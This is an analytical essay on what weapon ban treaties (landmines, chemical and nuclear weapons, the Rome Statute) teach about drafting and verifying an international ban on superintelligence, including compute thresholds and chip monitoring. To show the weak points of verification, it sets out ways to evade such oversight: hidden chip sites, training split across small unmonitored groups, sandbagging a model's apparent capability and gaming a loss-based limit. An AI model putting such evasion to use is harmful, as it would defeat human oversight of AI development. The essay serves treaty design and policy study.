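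Disputes about the nuclear ban are therefore mostly about which acts it forbids. The Arms Control Association lists making, possessing, transferring and installing the weapons, as well as assisting with any prohibited activity. Assistance is the broadest of these. An umbrella state, which relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defence, would have to work out whether it could still join the alliance's nuclear planning or train pilots for nuclear missions. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to name financing and transit as forbidden acts. The final text mentions neither, so governments can disagree about whether a loan to a missile manufacturer counts as assistance.

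A ban can also work without describing a class of weapon. Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that past agreements have prohibited weapons by their physical description, how they function, their effects and particular uses. One rule, for example, forbids dropping incendiary weapons from the air on targets among concentrations of civilians, but leaves the weapons themselves legal. She offers this as a lesson for the talks on autonomous weapons, where some governments insist on agreeing on a definition first.

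An AI treaty could copy the list of acts fairly easily, but its drafters would need to choose the acts carefully. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes banning the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above a set limit. Read literally, this would outlaw models that people already have on their own computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They accept that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, and their draft would let people keep using such models but forbid further large-scale training of them.

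### Chemicals and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

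Chlorine shows why the negotiators needed such a rule. Waterworks all over the world use it to make water safe to drink, so no government would have agreed to ban it, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian government forces dropped it on towns during the civil war. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and also an ingredient of mustard gas. An ink company can have drums of it, but a defence ministry with no ink factory would struggle to justify having a hundred tonnes. The condition about quantities is important because it lets outsiders judge intentions from amounts they can measure.

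The convention also lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, but the ban covers more than the listed chemicals. Novichok nerve agents were not listed in 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, but using one as a poison was already illegal. The parties added Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

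Purposes can be hard to define, however. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol anaesthetic, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Russia could point out that law enforcement was a permitted purpose. The parties did not decide until 2021 that police may not use such aerosols, and Russia voted against the decision.

### Would a purpose test work for AI?

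AI is much more like chlorine than like a landmine, because it has an enormous civilian market. Nobody sells landmines to households or hospitals, so the Mine Ban Treaty could prohibit making, storing and trading them outright, with an exception for the few that deminers need for training. AI is also more flexible than chemicals, since a single model can tutor a student and help someone plan a cyberattack within the same hour, without anyone having to ship or refit anything.

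A purpose test would suit some of the dangers. For example, governments could forbid anyone to build or use AI to make biological weapons, and still allow drug research with very similar models. The line between the two would be blurry, as it is for chemicals.

For superintelligence, the test mostly fails to address the fear, which is that a developer with decent intentions will lose control of what it builds. Every leading laboratory would declare a peaceful purpose, probably sincerely, but an inspector could not tell from the declaration whether the system was safe.

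Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a legal presumption. Under their draft, anyone who trains AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. This goes further than the chemical convention's rule about quantities. A chemical company can defend a large stock by showing what it is for, but under the AI draft a developer with good reasons would still need the authorities' approval in advance.

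Under the draft, such approvals also deal with dual use. The authorities could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety testing and other work they consider safe, even for training above the main limit. That would protect many useful, specialised systems, but it would do less for general-purpose models, the ones that companies most want to improve and that the drafters fear.

Governments would probably fight hardest over these exceptions. Bruun concludes that states' views of a weapon's military usefulness have been among the strongest influences on how past agreements defined and regulated weapons. With AI, economic usefulness would add to the pressure for high limits and broad exceptions.

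### Drawing the line at capability

A ban based on capability would come closest to targeting what people fear, but the drafts define that capability differently. Miotti defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains". Scher and colleagues define it as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system slightly better than people at most things would meet Miotti's definition but might be far too weak to meet Scher and colleagues' definition.

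Miotti would also ban artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks and is not confined to a narrow field. In 2023 that described a future technology. By late 2026 lawyers could reasonably argue either that several products on sale already fit the description or that they do not, because they still do some things badly. A definition this open to dispute is a poor basis for a prohibition.

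The more serious difficulty is testing. An inspector can settle most arguments about a mine by safely taking it apart and looking at the fuse. Nobody can examine a trained model in the same way to find out what it can do, and testing directly whether an AI could destroy humanity would be unsafe. Testing a finished model may also come too late. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

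Setting the limits well below superintelligence would make the tests less dangerous. Several company leaders proposed limits like this in late 2026, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested limits measured against human abilities, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted authorities to be able to stop training or release above certain capability levels when safety assurances were missing, even if nobody had identified an immediate threat. These proposals set conditions for going further, whereas a ban treaty would need a level at which everyone had to stop. The proposed limits would still need trustworthy tests, and a developer could try to pass by making its model look weaker than it was.

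### Limits on training compute

Because capability is so hard to test, the drafts use a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before they start training. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the number gives some indication of capability, though Miotti's draft acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy.

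Scher and colleagues propose the same limits as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts also define superintelligence in the same words, but they differ in who could change the limits.

| Draft | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Who could change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 operations | 10^21 | A future agency, with a review by the parties at least once a year |
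| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 | The head of a technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China, each with a veto |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 | The head of a technical secretariat for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 operations to train its V3 model, roughly three times the upper limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. They set it below the state of the art to leave a margin for error, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. Reaching the lower limit of 10^22 would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach it by accident.

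Even a number this simple needs careful legal drafting. Miotti counts operations at 32-bit precision, whereas Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations as their standard, so a limit of 10^24 is not quite the same in both. Treaty lawyers would also have to decide when several training runs count as one. A limit on training also misses part of what makes a model capable, because developers can get better answers by using more computing power when running the model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

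Scher and colleagues cite older treaties with numerical limits as precedents. In 1922 the main naval powers capped the size of their fleets and scrapped dozens of warships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the major powers were parties to these treaties. And while a kiloton of explosive force is the same in any year, what a developer can achieve with 10^24 operations keeps changing.

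### How fast a fixed limit loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale of capability and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. At that rate, it will take about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. A law that bans training above 10^25 would still cover the model after one year, but not after two. Under the drafts' limit of 10^24, the model would become legal after about two years and seven months. A fixed limit therefore permits increasingly strong models over time, without anyone breaking or amending the treaty.

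The sixfold rate is uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, the model in the example would fall below 10^24 after a little more than four years, and at twofold after between six and seven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two popular estimates of training efficiency are misleading. Small models may also gain less than large ones. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more when developers had more computing power, so progress under a strict limit might be slower than the historical average.

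Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed to about a seventh. Another invention of that size could make a carefully chosen limit ineffective with little warning. Their draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a much more intrusive kind of ban.

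In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that this threshold alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead.

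That is a problem for laws that set the limit at 10^26 operations. The implications for the draft treaties are less clear, because their limit is a hundred times lower and a model can use well under 10^26 operations while still far exceeding 10^24. The word "most" also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more.

### Measuring the result of training instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text during the early stage of training when it learns to do so. Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. This limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because loss measures the result of the training rather than the computing power used.

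Unfortunately, developers now get much of their progress from later training, in which models practise solving problems and learn from the results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 has much the same loss on OpenAI's own graph as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

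Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would fail completely at predicting any text with a Z in it, so it would score badly enough on this measure to stay within the limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having as one of several. Kaplan, too, would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of how much AI contributes to developing its successors.

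### Revising the limits

Supporters of compute thresholds respond to the problem of decay by proposing that a technical body lower the numbers, and all the drafts in the table provide for this. The body would have to move quickly. At a sixfold annual rate, developers can get about 16 per cent more out of the same limit after a month's delay, and six times as much if the change waits a year for the next conference.

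Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The two countries may not join without this power, but it would let either of them keep the limits loose by doing nothing. The If Anyone Builds It version would let a majority of its council decide, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. Smaller states would understandably prefer that arrangement, but the United States and China would not.

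The limits would also have to cover more and more ordinary computing. To keep pace with a sixfold annual improvement for three years, the body would need to divide every threshold by 216. The threshold for oversight would fall from 10^22 operations to about 4.6×10^19, which a single H100 running at full speed could complete in 13 hours. A rule that began with large data centres would then apply to someone with one expensive chip, so monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough to check compliance.

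Finally, the technical body would need to know how efficient the best training methods had become. Scher and colleagues propose that it learn this by monitoring the medium-sized training runs the treaty still allowed. A coalition without the United States and China could monitor few of the runs that mattered, so it would have to rely on outside estimates and whatever companies chose to publish. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses. A coalition that trusted those estimates would have set its limit too high.

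As a fallback, each draft bans superintelligence itself as well as training above the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure, and its general rule covered Novichok while its lists were out of date. Investigators could identify the poison after the Salisbury attack and say that someone had broken the rule, but if the drafters' fears about superintelligence are right, there might be nobody left to investigate a violation.

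## Verifying a ban and destroying existing stocks

Members of a ban treaty need a way to check whether the others are complying. When governments met in Bonn in April 1997 to discuss the landmine treaty, some wanted inspections like those in arms control agreements, while others thought a humanitarian treaty could do without them. They settled on deadlines, annual reports and a procedure for investigating suspected violations, but created no inspectorate.

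### Destroying mines and clearing land

A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty has four years to destroy its stocks and cannot get an extension. The treaty has worked best at getting stocks destroyed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed all of theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks, although their deadlines passed in March 2008 and June 2010. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but that the two countries paused the transfers the next year. Once a government has decided to give up its stocks, destroying them is fairly simple because the army knows where they are stored.

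Clearing land is much slower. Members have ten years, but they can repeatedly ask the other members for extensions of up to ten years. Human Rights Watch counts 32 members that have cleared all their known minefields since 1999, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. But *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, already listed Oman as the 33rd.

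In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing all clearance by 2025. Only five met it, and 26 of the 32 countries still working to a deadline had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. Thirteen asked for extensions between January and October 2025. Cambodia got its third extension, which runs to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). Argentina asked for three more years because it does not control the Falkland Islands, which it claims and which Britain finished clearing in 2020. Lebanon, a member only since November 2026, would have to release about 0.8 square kilometres of land a year to meet its 2036 deadline, but it released 0.22 in 2025, according to Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines*.

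The total area of "released" land can rise while physical clearance falls, as happened in 2024. Members released 1,115 square kilometres that year, but for 80 per cent of it, surveyors had studied records, talked to residents and concluded that the land held no mines. These surveys are useful because they let farmers return to the land. Deminers worldwide cleared 175 square kilometres in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023. In 2025 they cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

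### Reports and fact-finding

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention requires each member to report by 30 April every year on its stocks, its minefields and its progress. *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows that only 79 of the 163 states that owed an annual report in 2025 had filed one when it was compiled. Antigua and Barbuda last reported in 2000, and Tuvalu has owed its first report since 2012.

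The overall reporting rate of 48 per cent overstates the problem, because 49 members have no duties left except reporting. Of the 34 states that still had land to clear, 26 had filed reports, as had Greece and Ukraine. Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among the eight that had not, and outsiders could have used their reports.

The reports also reveal a loophole. The treaty lets members keep only the minimum number of mines "absolutely necessary" for training deminers. Bangladesh keeps 12,050 and reported using none of them in 2024, but no official has the power to rule that this is too many.

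Under Article 8 of the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to a meeting of all the members, who can vote by simple majority to send up to nine experts. The experts must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay in the country for up to 14 days. The accused state has to let them see relevant places, though it can protect sensitive equipment and information.

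According to the Delegation of Thailand (2025), Thailand was the first member to use this procedure, in 2025. Seven Thai soldiers had lost legs to mines near the Cambodian border within a few months. Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow (2025), told the other members that Cambodia had laid the mines recently, and cited observers from the regional body ASEAN and video of Cambodian personnel training with the same type of mine. Cambodia had already maintained that the devices were old, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. It replied that it had laid no antipersonnel mines since joining the treaty, and called for a cooperative investigation (Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority, *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8*, 2025). Thailand then asked the Secretary-General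 to help set up an independent fact-finding mission.

Cambodia was at the time one of the four members of the treaty's compliance committee. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Cambodia was still rejecting the accusations at the treaty's next annual meeting, the Cambodian news site CEN (2026) reported. The procedure let Thailand complain formally, but it didn't quickly answer a question that experts can often settle by examining the condition of a mine and the soil around it.

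### The campaigners' monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has filled part of this gap since 1999 by publishing its own yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*, which draws on member organisations in more than 100 countries. Its researchers compare what governments declare with news coverage, casualty records, photographs of mines and interviews. They also publicly name violators, which diplomats are often reluctant to do.

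The researchers also grade their evidence. The 2025 edition described extensive mine use by Russia and Myanmar, and "increasing indications" of use by Ukraine on an unclear scale. It also reported that Thailand had accused Cambodia of using mines, which Cambodia denied. By the next edition, the researchers had enough evidence to state that Ukraine was using and producing mines. They had not confirmed the reports from the Thai-Cambodian border, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

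The campaign uses its list of producers both to collect facts and to put pressure on governments. The 2025 list had 12 countries, but the researchers thought only four were actively making or developing antipersonnel mines. The other eight, including China and Singapore, stayed on the list because they had not promised never to do so. A government that wants to be taken off the list can make that promise.

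Casualty figures provide a further check, because casualties are harder to hide than the laying of mines. The number of people killed or injured by factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, which is hard to explain without a good deal of new use.

The campaign's methods work less well before anyone uses a mine. Its researchers have no right to enter warehouses, so they depend heavily on governments' own declarations of their stocks. The campaign also advocates for the treaty, which gives accused governments an excuse to dismiss its findings. Still, it has published 28 editions of checkable claims and built a reputation it could lose, and a government that disputes a figure can publish its own evidence.

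### How a nuclear-armed state would disarm

The nuclear ban gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons before joining, but then it must cooperate with an international authority that verifies the destruction. Or it can join first, but then it must take its weapons out of operation at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them by a fixed date. In 2022 the members set a limit of ten years for the destruction, with a possible extension of up to five.

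South Africa showed that the first route can work. It dismantled its six bombs in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then compared its production records with the uranium that remained. The inspectors had the new government's full cooperation and a very small arsenal to account for.

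Critics find two weaknesses in the nuclear ban's provisions. First, it doesn't name the authority that would verify disarmament and leaves members to designate one later, as the Arms Control Association explains. Second, the minimum inspection standard for members without nuclear weapons is a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which inspectors mainly check the nuclear material a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under such an agreement. The IAEA responded with a stronger standard, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but the nuclear ban does not oblige every member to adopt it.

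The ban's supporters reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the Additional Protocol either, and that the ban requires any member that already has one to keep it. A state that gives up nuclear weapons must also accept stricter safeguards, which must be able to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Nobody can sensibly design the authority before knowing which arsenal it will inspect.

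These are fair answers for a treaty whose members have no warheads. They would not reassure a government considering disarmament, which would want to know in advance how anyone could catch a rival that kept twenty bombs in a tunnel. Another problem is that inspectors who look closely at a warhead can learn how to build one. Britain and Norway spent years developing equipment to confirm that an object was a warhead without revealing its design.

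### What inspectors achieved with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most thorough verification of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapon. Members declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle the chemicals of greatest concern. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the destruction and make routine visits to industrial plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

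In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. It finished 11 years after the final deadline, but inspectors had been able to follow the work. Their record on undeclared weapons is much worse. Libya joined in 2004 but kept back some mustard gas, which a new government revealed after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, then attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW came to suspect that more than 100 sites were linked to chemical weapons, far more than Assad had declared. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stock, and a few months later Novichok was used in the Salisbury attack.

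Inspectors were suspicious of Syria long before Assad fell, and kept recording gaps in its declaration. But in the convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, the strongest tool available. A government that requests one may have to reveal what its spies know, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return.

### Why the tolerable error is smaller for AI

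A verification system for landmines or chemical weapons can miss a fair amount and still be worth having. The landmine ban has survived all of its known violations. Greece's leftover mines violate the treaty, but they do not make cleared fields in Mozambique any less safe. Even Syria's hidden chemical weapons, which killed many people, did not give other members of the chemical weapons ban a strong reason to rebuild their own stocks.

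A ban on superintelligence would leave far less room for error, if its supporters are right about the danger. One successful secret project could bring about what every other member had given up AI development to prevent. Fear of such a project could also break the treaty before anyone built anything, since a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

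Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses about the time needed to reach the existing frontier, and superintelligence could take much longer. But they suggest how soon inspectors would have to find a hidden project, whereas the landmine campaign has been able to wait nearly two decades for Greece to finish destroying its stockpile.

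### Counting the chips

Specialised chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to its buyer.

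Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, compulsory declarations, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Their draft would then require owners to move any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

The previous section estimated that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. The table below uses that estimate to show how long larger hidden sites would need, which helps in judging how many chips inspectors could miss without undermining a ban. It assumes that the chips work together without losing efficiency, and allows 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

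| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 2 years | about 190 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 11 days | about 3 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | 16 weeks | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 11 days | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, because it would need a large building, heavy cooling equipment and as much electricity as a small city. A site with 10,000 would use no more power than many factories and ordinary data centres, but in 16 weeks it could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's upper limit for a training run. If the world had ten million such chips, inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of them, an exceptionally good result by the standards of landmine stockpiles, and still miss enough to equip the smaller site.

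A training run of 10^26 operations might not produce anything dangerous, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require. But as training methods improve, a hidden site of fixed size can train more capable models every year.

Cheats could also spread their chips across many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a language model with ten billion parameters on machines on three continents, using up to 112 H100 chips at a time in groups of eight. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, each group would be too small to count as a monitored facility, but the whole run took roughly 6×10^22 operations, six times their draft's threshold for requiring approval. Training a frontier model this way would be far slower and more awkward, but inspectors could not rule it out just by looking for large buildings.

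### Checking what the chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owners are only running existing models, which the draft allows, or secretly training new ones above the lower threshold. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers will later build tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips, which would allow fewer visits and more freedom for harmless uses. Their coalition would still have to develop those mechanisms.

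Training used to look quite different from answering users' questions, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. The difference has shrunk because, in the later stages of training, a model practises on problems by generating large numbers of answers, and this uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers.

Inspectors could check a declared training run against the developer's records. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the snapshots match what the developer declared. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret run occupied 1 per cent of the chips at a site, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at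 least one chip used for that run (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

This is encouraging for large, declared data centres. It doesn't help with sites that inspectors don't know about, which chemical weapons inspectors also handled badly. The snapshots also contain a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to check them without learning too much, as they would with warheads. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

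The draft's restriction on research into better training methods would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This might work well against a big company where hundreds of employees know about the research. A few researchers with a good idea and a small, legal computing cluster would leave far less evidence. A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify for similar reasons, and the treaty that bans them has no inspections.

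In late 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that their system would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then, but they saw no political will to do so. They warned that delay would make the task harder because chips would spread to more places and more companies would learn to make them.

### What a coalition could verify without the major powers

Scher and colleagues designed their system for an agreement led by the United States and China, with special provisions for the two to check on each other. A coalition without them could not send inspectors into their data centres. It might have some control over the supply of new chips if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make essential equipment and memory. Taiwan would be harder to include because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

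Campaigners could try to monitor AI as *Landmine Monitor* monitors mines. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite pictures and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest data centres, and a public list of who owns how much computing power would help any future inspectorate. But violations would be harder to detect than they are with mines. Landmine researchers can learn of a violation from a wounded farmer, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model.

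## Criminal liability for individuals under the Rome Statute

Inspectors who find a forbidden data centre still need a way to make its owners stop. The Rome Statute is one possible model, because its court can sometimes try people from countries that never joined. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce (2025) recommends that drafters of an AI treaty study this court, because companies and individual researchers build advanced AI, while most arms control law deals with governments.

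### Whom the court can charge

The Rome Statute defines the court's four crimes narrowly (International Criminal Court, 2021). Genocide requires an intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Murder, torture and similar acts are crimes against humanity only when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation. War crimes require an armed conflict. Aggression means using a state's armed forces in clear violation of the UN Charter, and only someone who effectively controls or directs that state's political or military action can commit it.

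A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' permission. Either way, the crime must have happened on the territory of a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction, or the suspect must be a citizen of one. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation anywhere in the world, as it did for Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011, though neither was a member of the court. The Council's permanent members can veto referrals of themselves or their allies. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

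Vladimir Putin's case shows how the court can pursue a citizen of a country that never joined. After the 2022 invasion, Russian officials took children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. Deporting people from occupied territory is a war crime under Article 8. Ukraine was not yet a member, but in 2015 its government had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from February 2014 onwards. This territorial jurisdiction applied to Putin even though he is a Russian citizen. Dozens of members referred the situation to the prosecutor. The court must defer to any genuine national prosecution, but no Russian court was going to try the president. The judges issued a warrant for his arrest in March 2023.

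The prosecutor could not charge Putin with the invasion itself. Under Article 15 bis, the court has no jurisdiction over aggression by citizens of non-members unless the Security Council refers the case, and Russia would veto a referral.

Arrests are the court's weak point, because it has no police and cannot hold a trial without the accused. Tajikistan, although a member of the court, has twice failed to arrest Putin when he visited, according to Human Rights Watch. A suspect's home government usually decides whether a warrant leads to a trial. The Philippine authorities, for example, handed over former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025, and the court scheduled his trial to begin on 30 November 2026.

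### Weapons in the statute

Article 8 makes it a war crime to use poison, poisonous gases or bullets that expand in the body. The 1998 text did not name nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The nuclear powers would not accept a text that listed nuclear weapons. Other states, many of them Arab, replied that it would be unfair to list the weapons poorer countries could afford and leave out the one rich countries relied on, so the negotiators dropped all three.

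The Rome Statute also has a clause on other weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. It covers a weapon only if the weapon is already under a comprehensive ban and the statute's member states have added it to an annex. They have never adopted an annex.

A commander can still commit a crime with a weapon that the Rome Statute doesn't list. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime whether the attacker uses a machete or a nuclear bomb. Many lawyers also think that the statute's provision on poisonous gases covers most chemical weapons. Listing a weapon mainly makes the prosecutor's job easier, since using it is then a crime whoever the target is.

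In 2017 the members added biological weapons, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers to the statute's list of war crimes. They did not adopt Belgium's proposal to add antipersonnel mines or Mexico's proposal to add nuclear weapons. Most countries have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the International Criminal Court still cannot try someone just for laying a mine.

Amendments like these apply to fewer people than the original crimes do. Under Article 121(5), if a member does not accept a change to the list of crimes, the court cannot try the new crime when that member's citizens commit it or when it happens on that member's territory. When the members adopted their first weapons amendment in 2010, they recorded their understanding that non-members would have the same protection. The prosecutor could therefore charge a Russian officer with deporting Ukrainian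 children, but probably not with the separate crime of using a blinding laser.

### Does the threat of prosecution deter anyone?

The best-known attempt to measure the court's effect is Jo and Simmons (2016), *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* They studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. Using a database of media reports, they counted the civilians whom governments or rebels killed deliberately. They estimated how this number changed when a country ratified the statute, when the court became more active, and when a country strengthened its own laws on international crimes. Their controls included civil war, the type of government and killings by the other side.

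Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after Michael Broache found duplicate entries in their data on rebels. Their original article had found that ratification made no difference to how many civilians rebels killed. In the corrected figures, ratification is associated with about 70 per cent more killing by rebels. The table shows their results as the number of civilians killed where 100 would otherwise have been killed.

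| Change | Killed by governments | Killed by rebels (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| The country ratifies the Rome Statute | 53 | 171 |
| The court takes one more action a year, such as opening an investigation | 57 | 89 |
| The country strengthens its own criminal law by one step on a four-point scale | 61 | 93, too close to 100 to count as an effect |

The figure of 53 would be a remarkable success if ratification caused it, but a government that already means to stop killing civilians has less to fear from the court and is more likely to join. To address this, Jo and Simmons compared countries that ratified with similar ones that had not, and the result held up. They acknowledge that such matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and a government's private intentions are one such difference.

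The estimate for the court's own activity is harder to believe. It is based on a worldwide count of the court's actions, so other global changes at the same time could explain the result. It also implies that three more actions a year would prevent over 80 per cent of killings by governments (0.57³ ≈ 0.19). That is a large effect for a court that did not convict anyone until 2012, after the data end.

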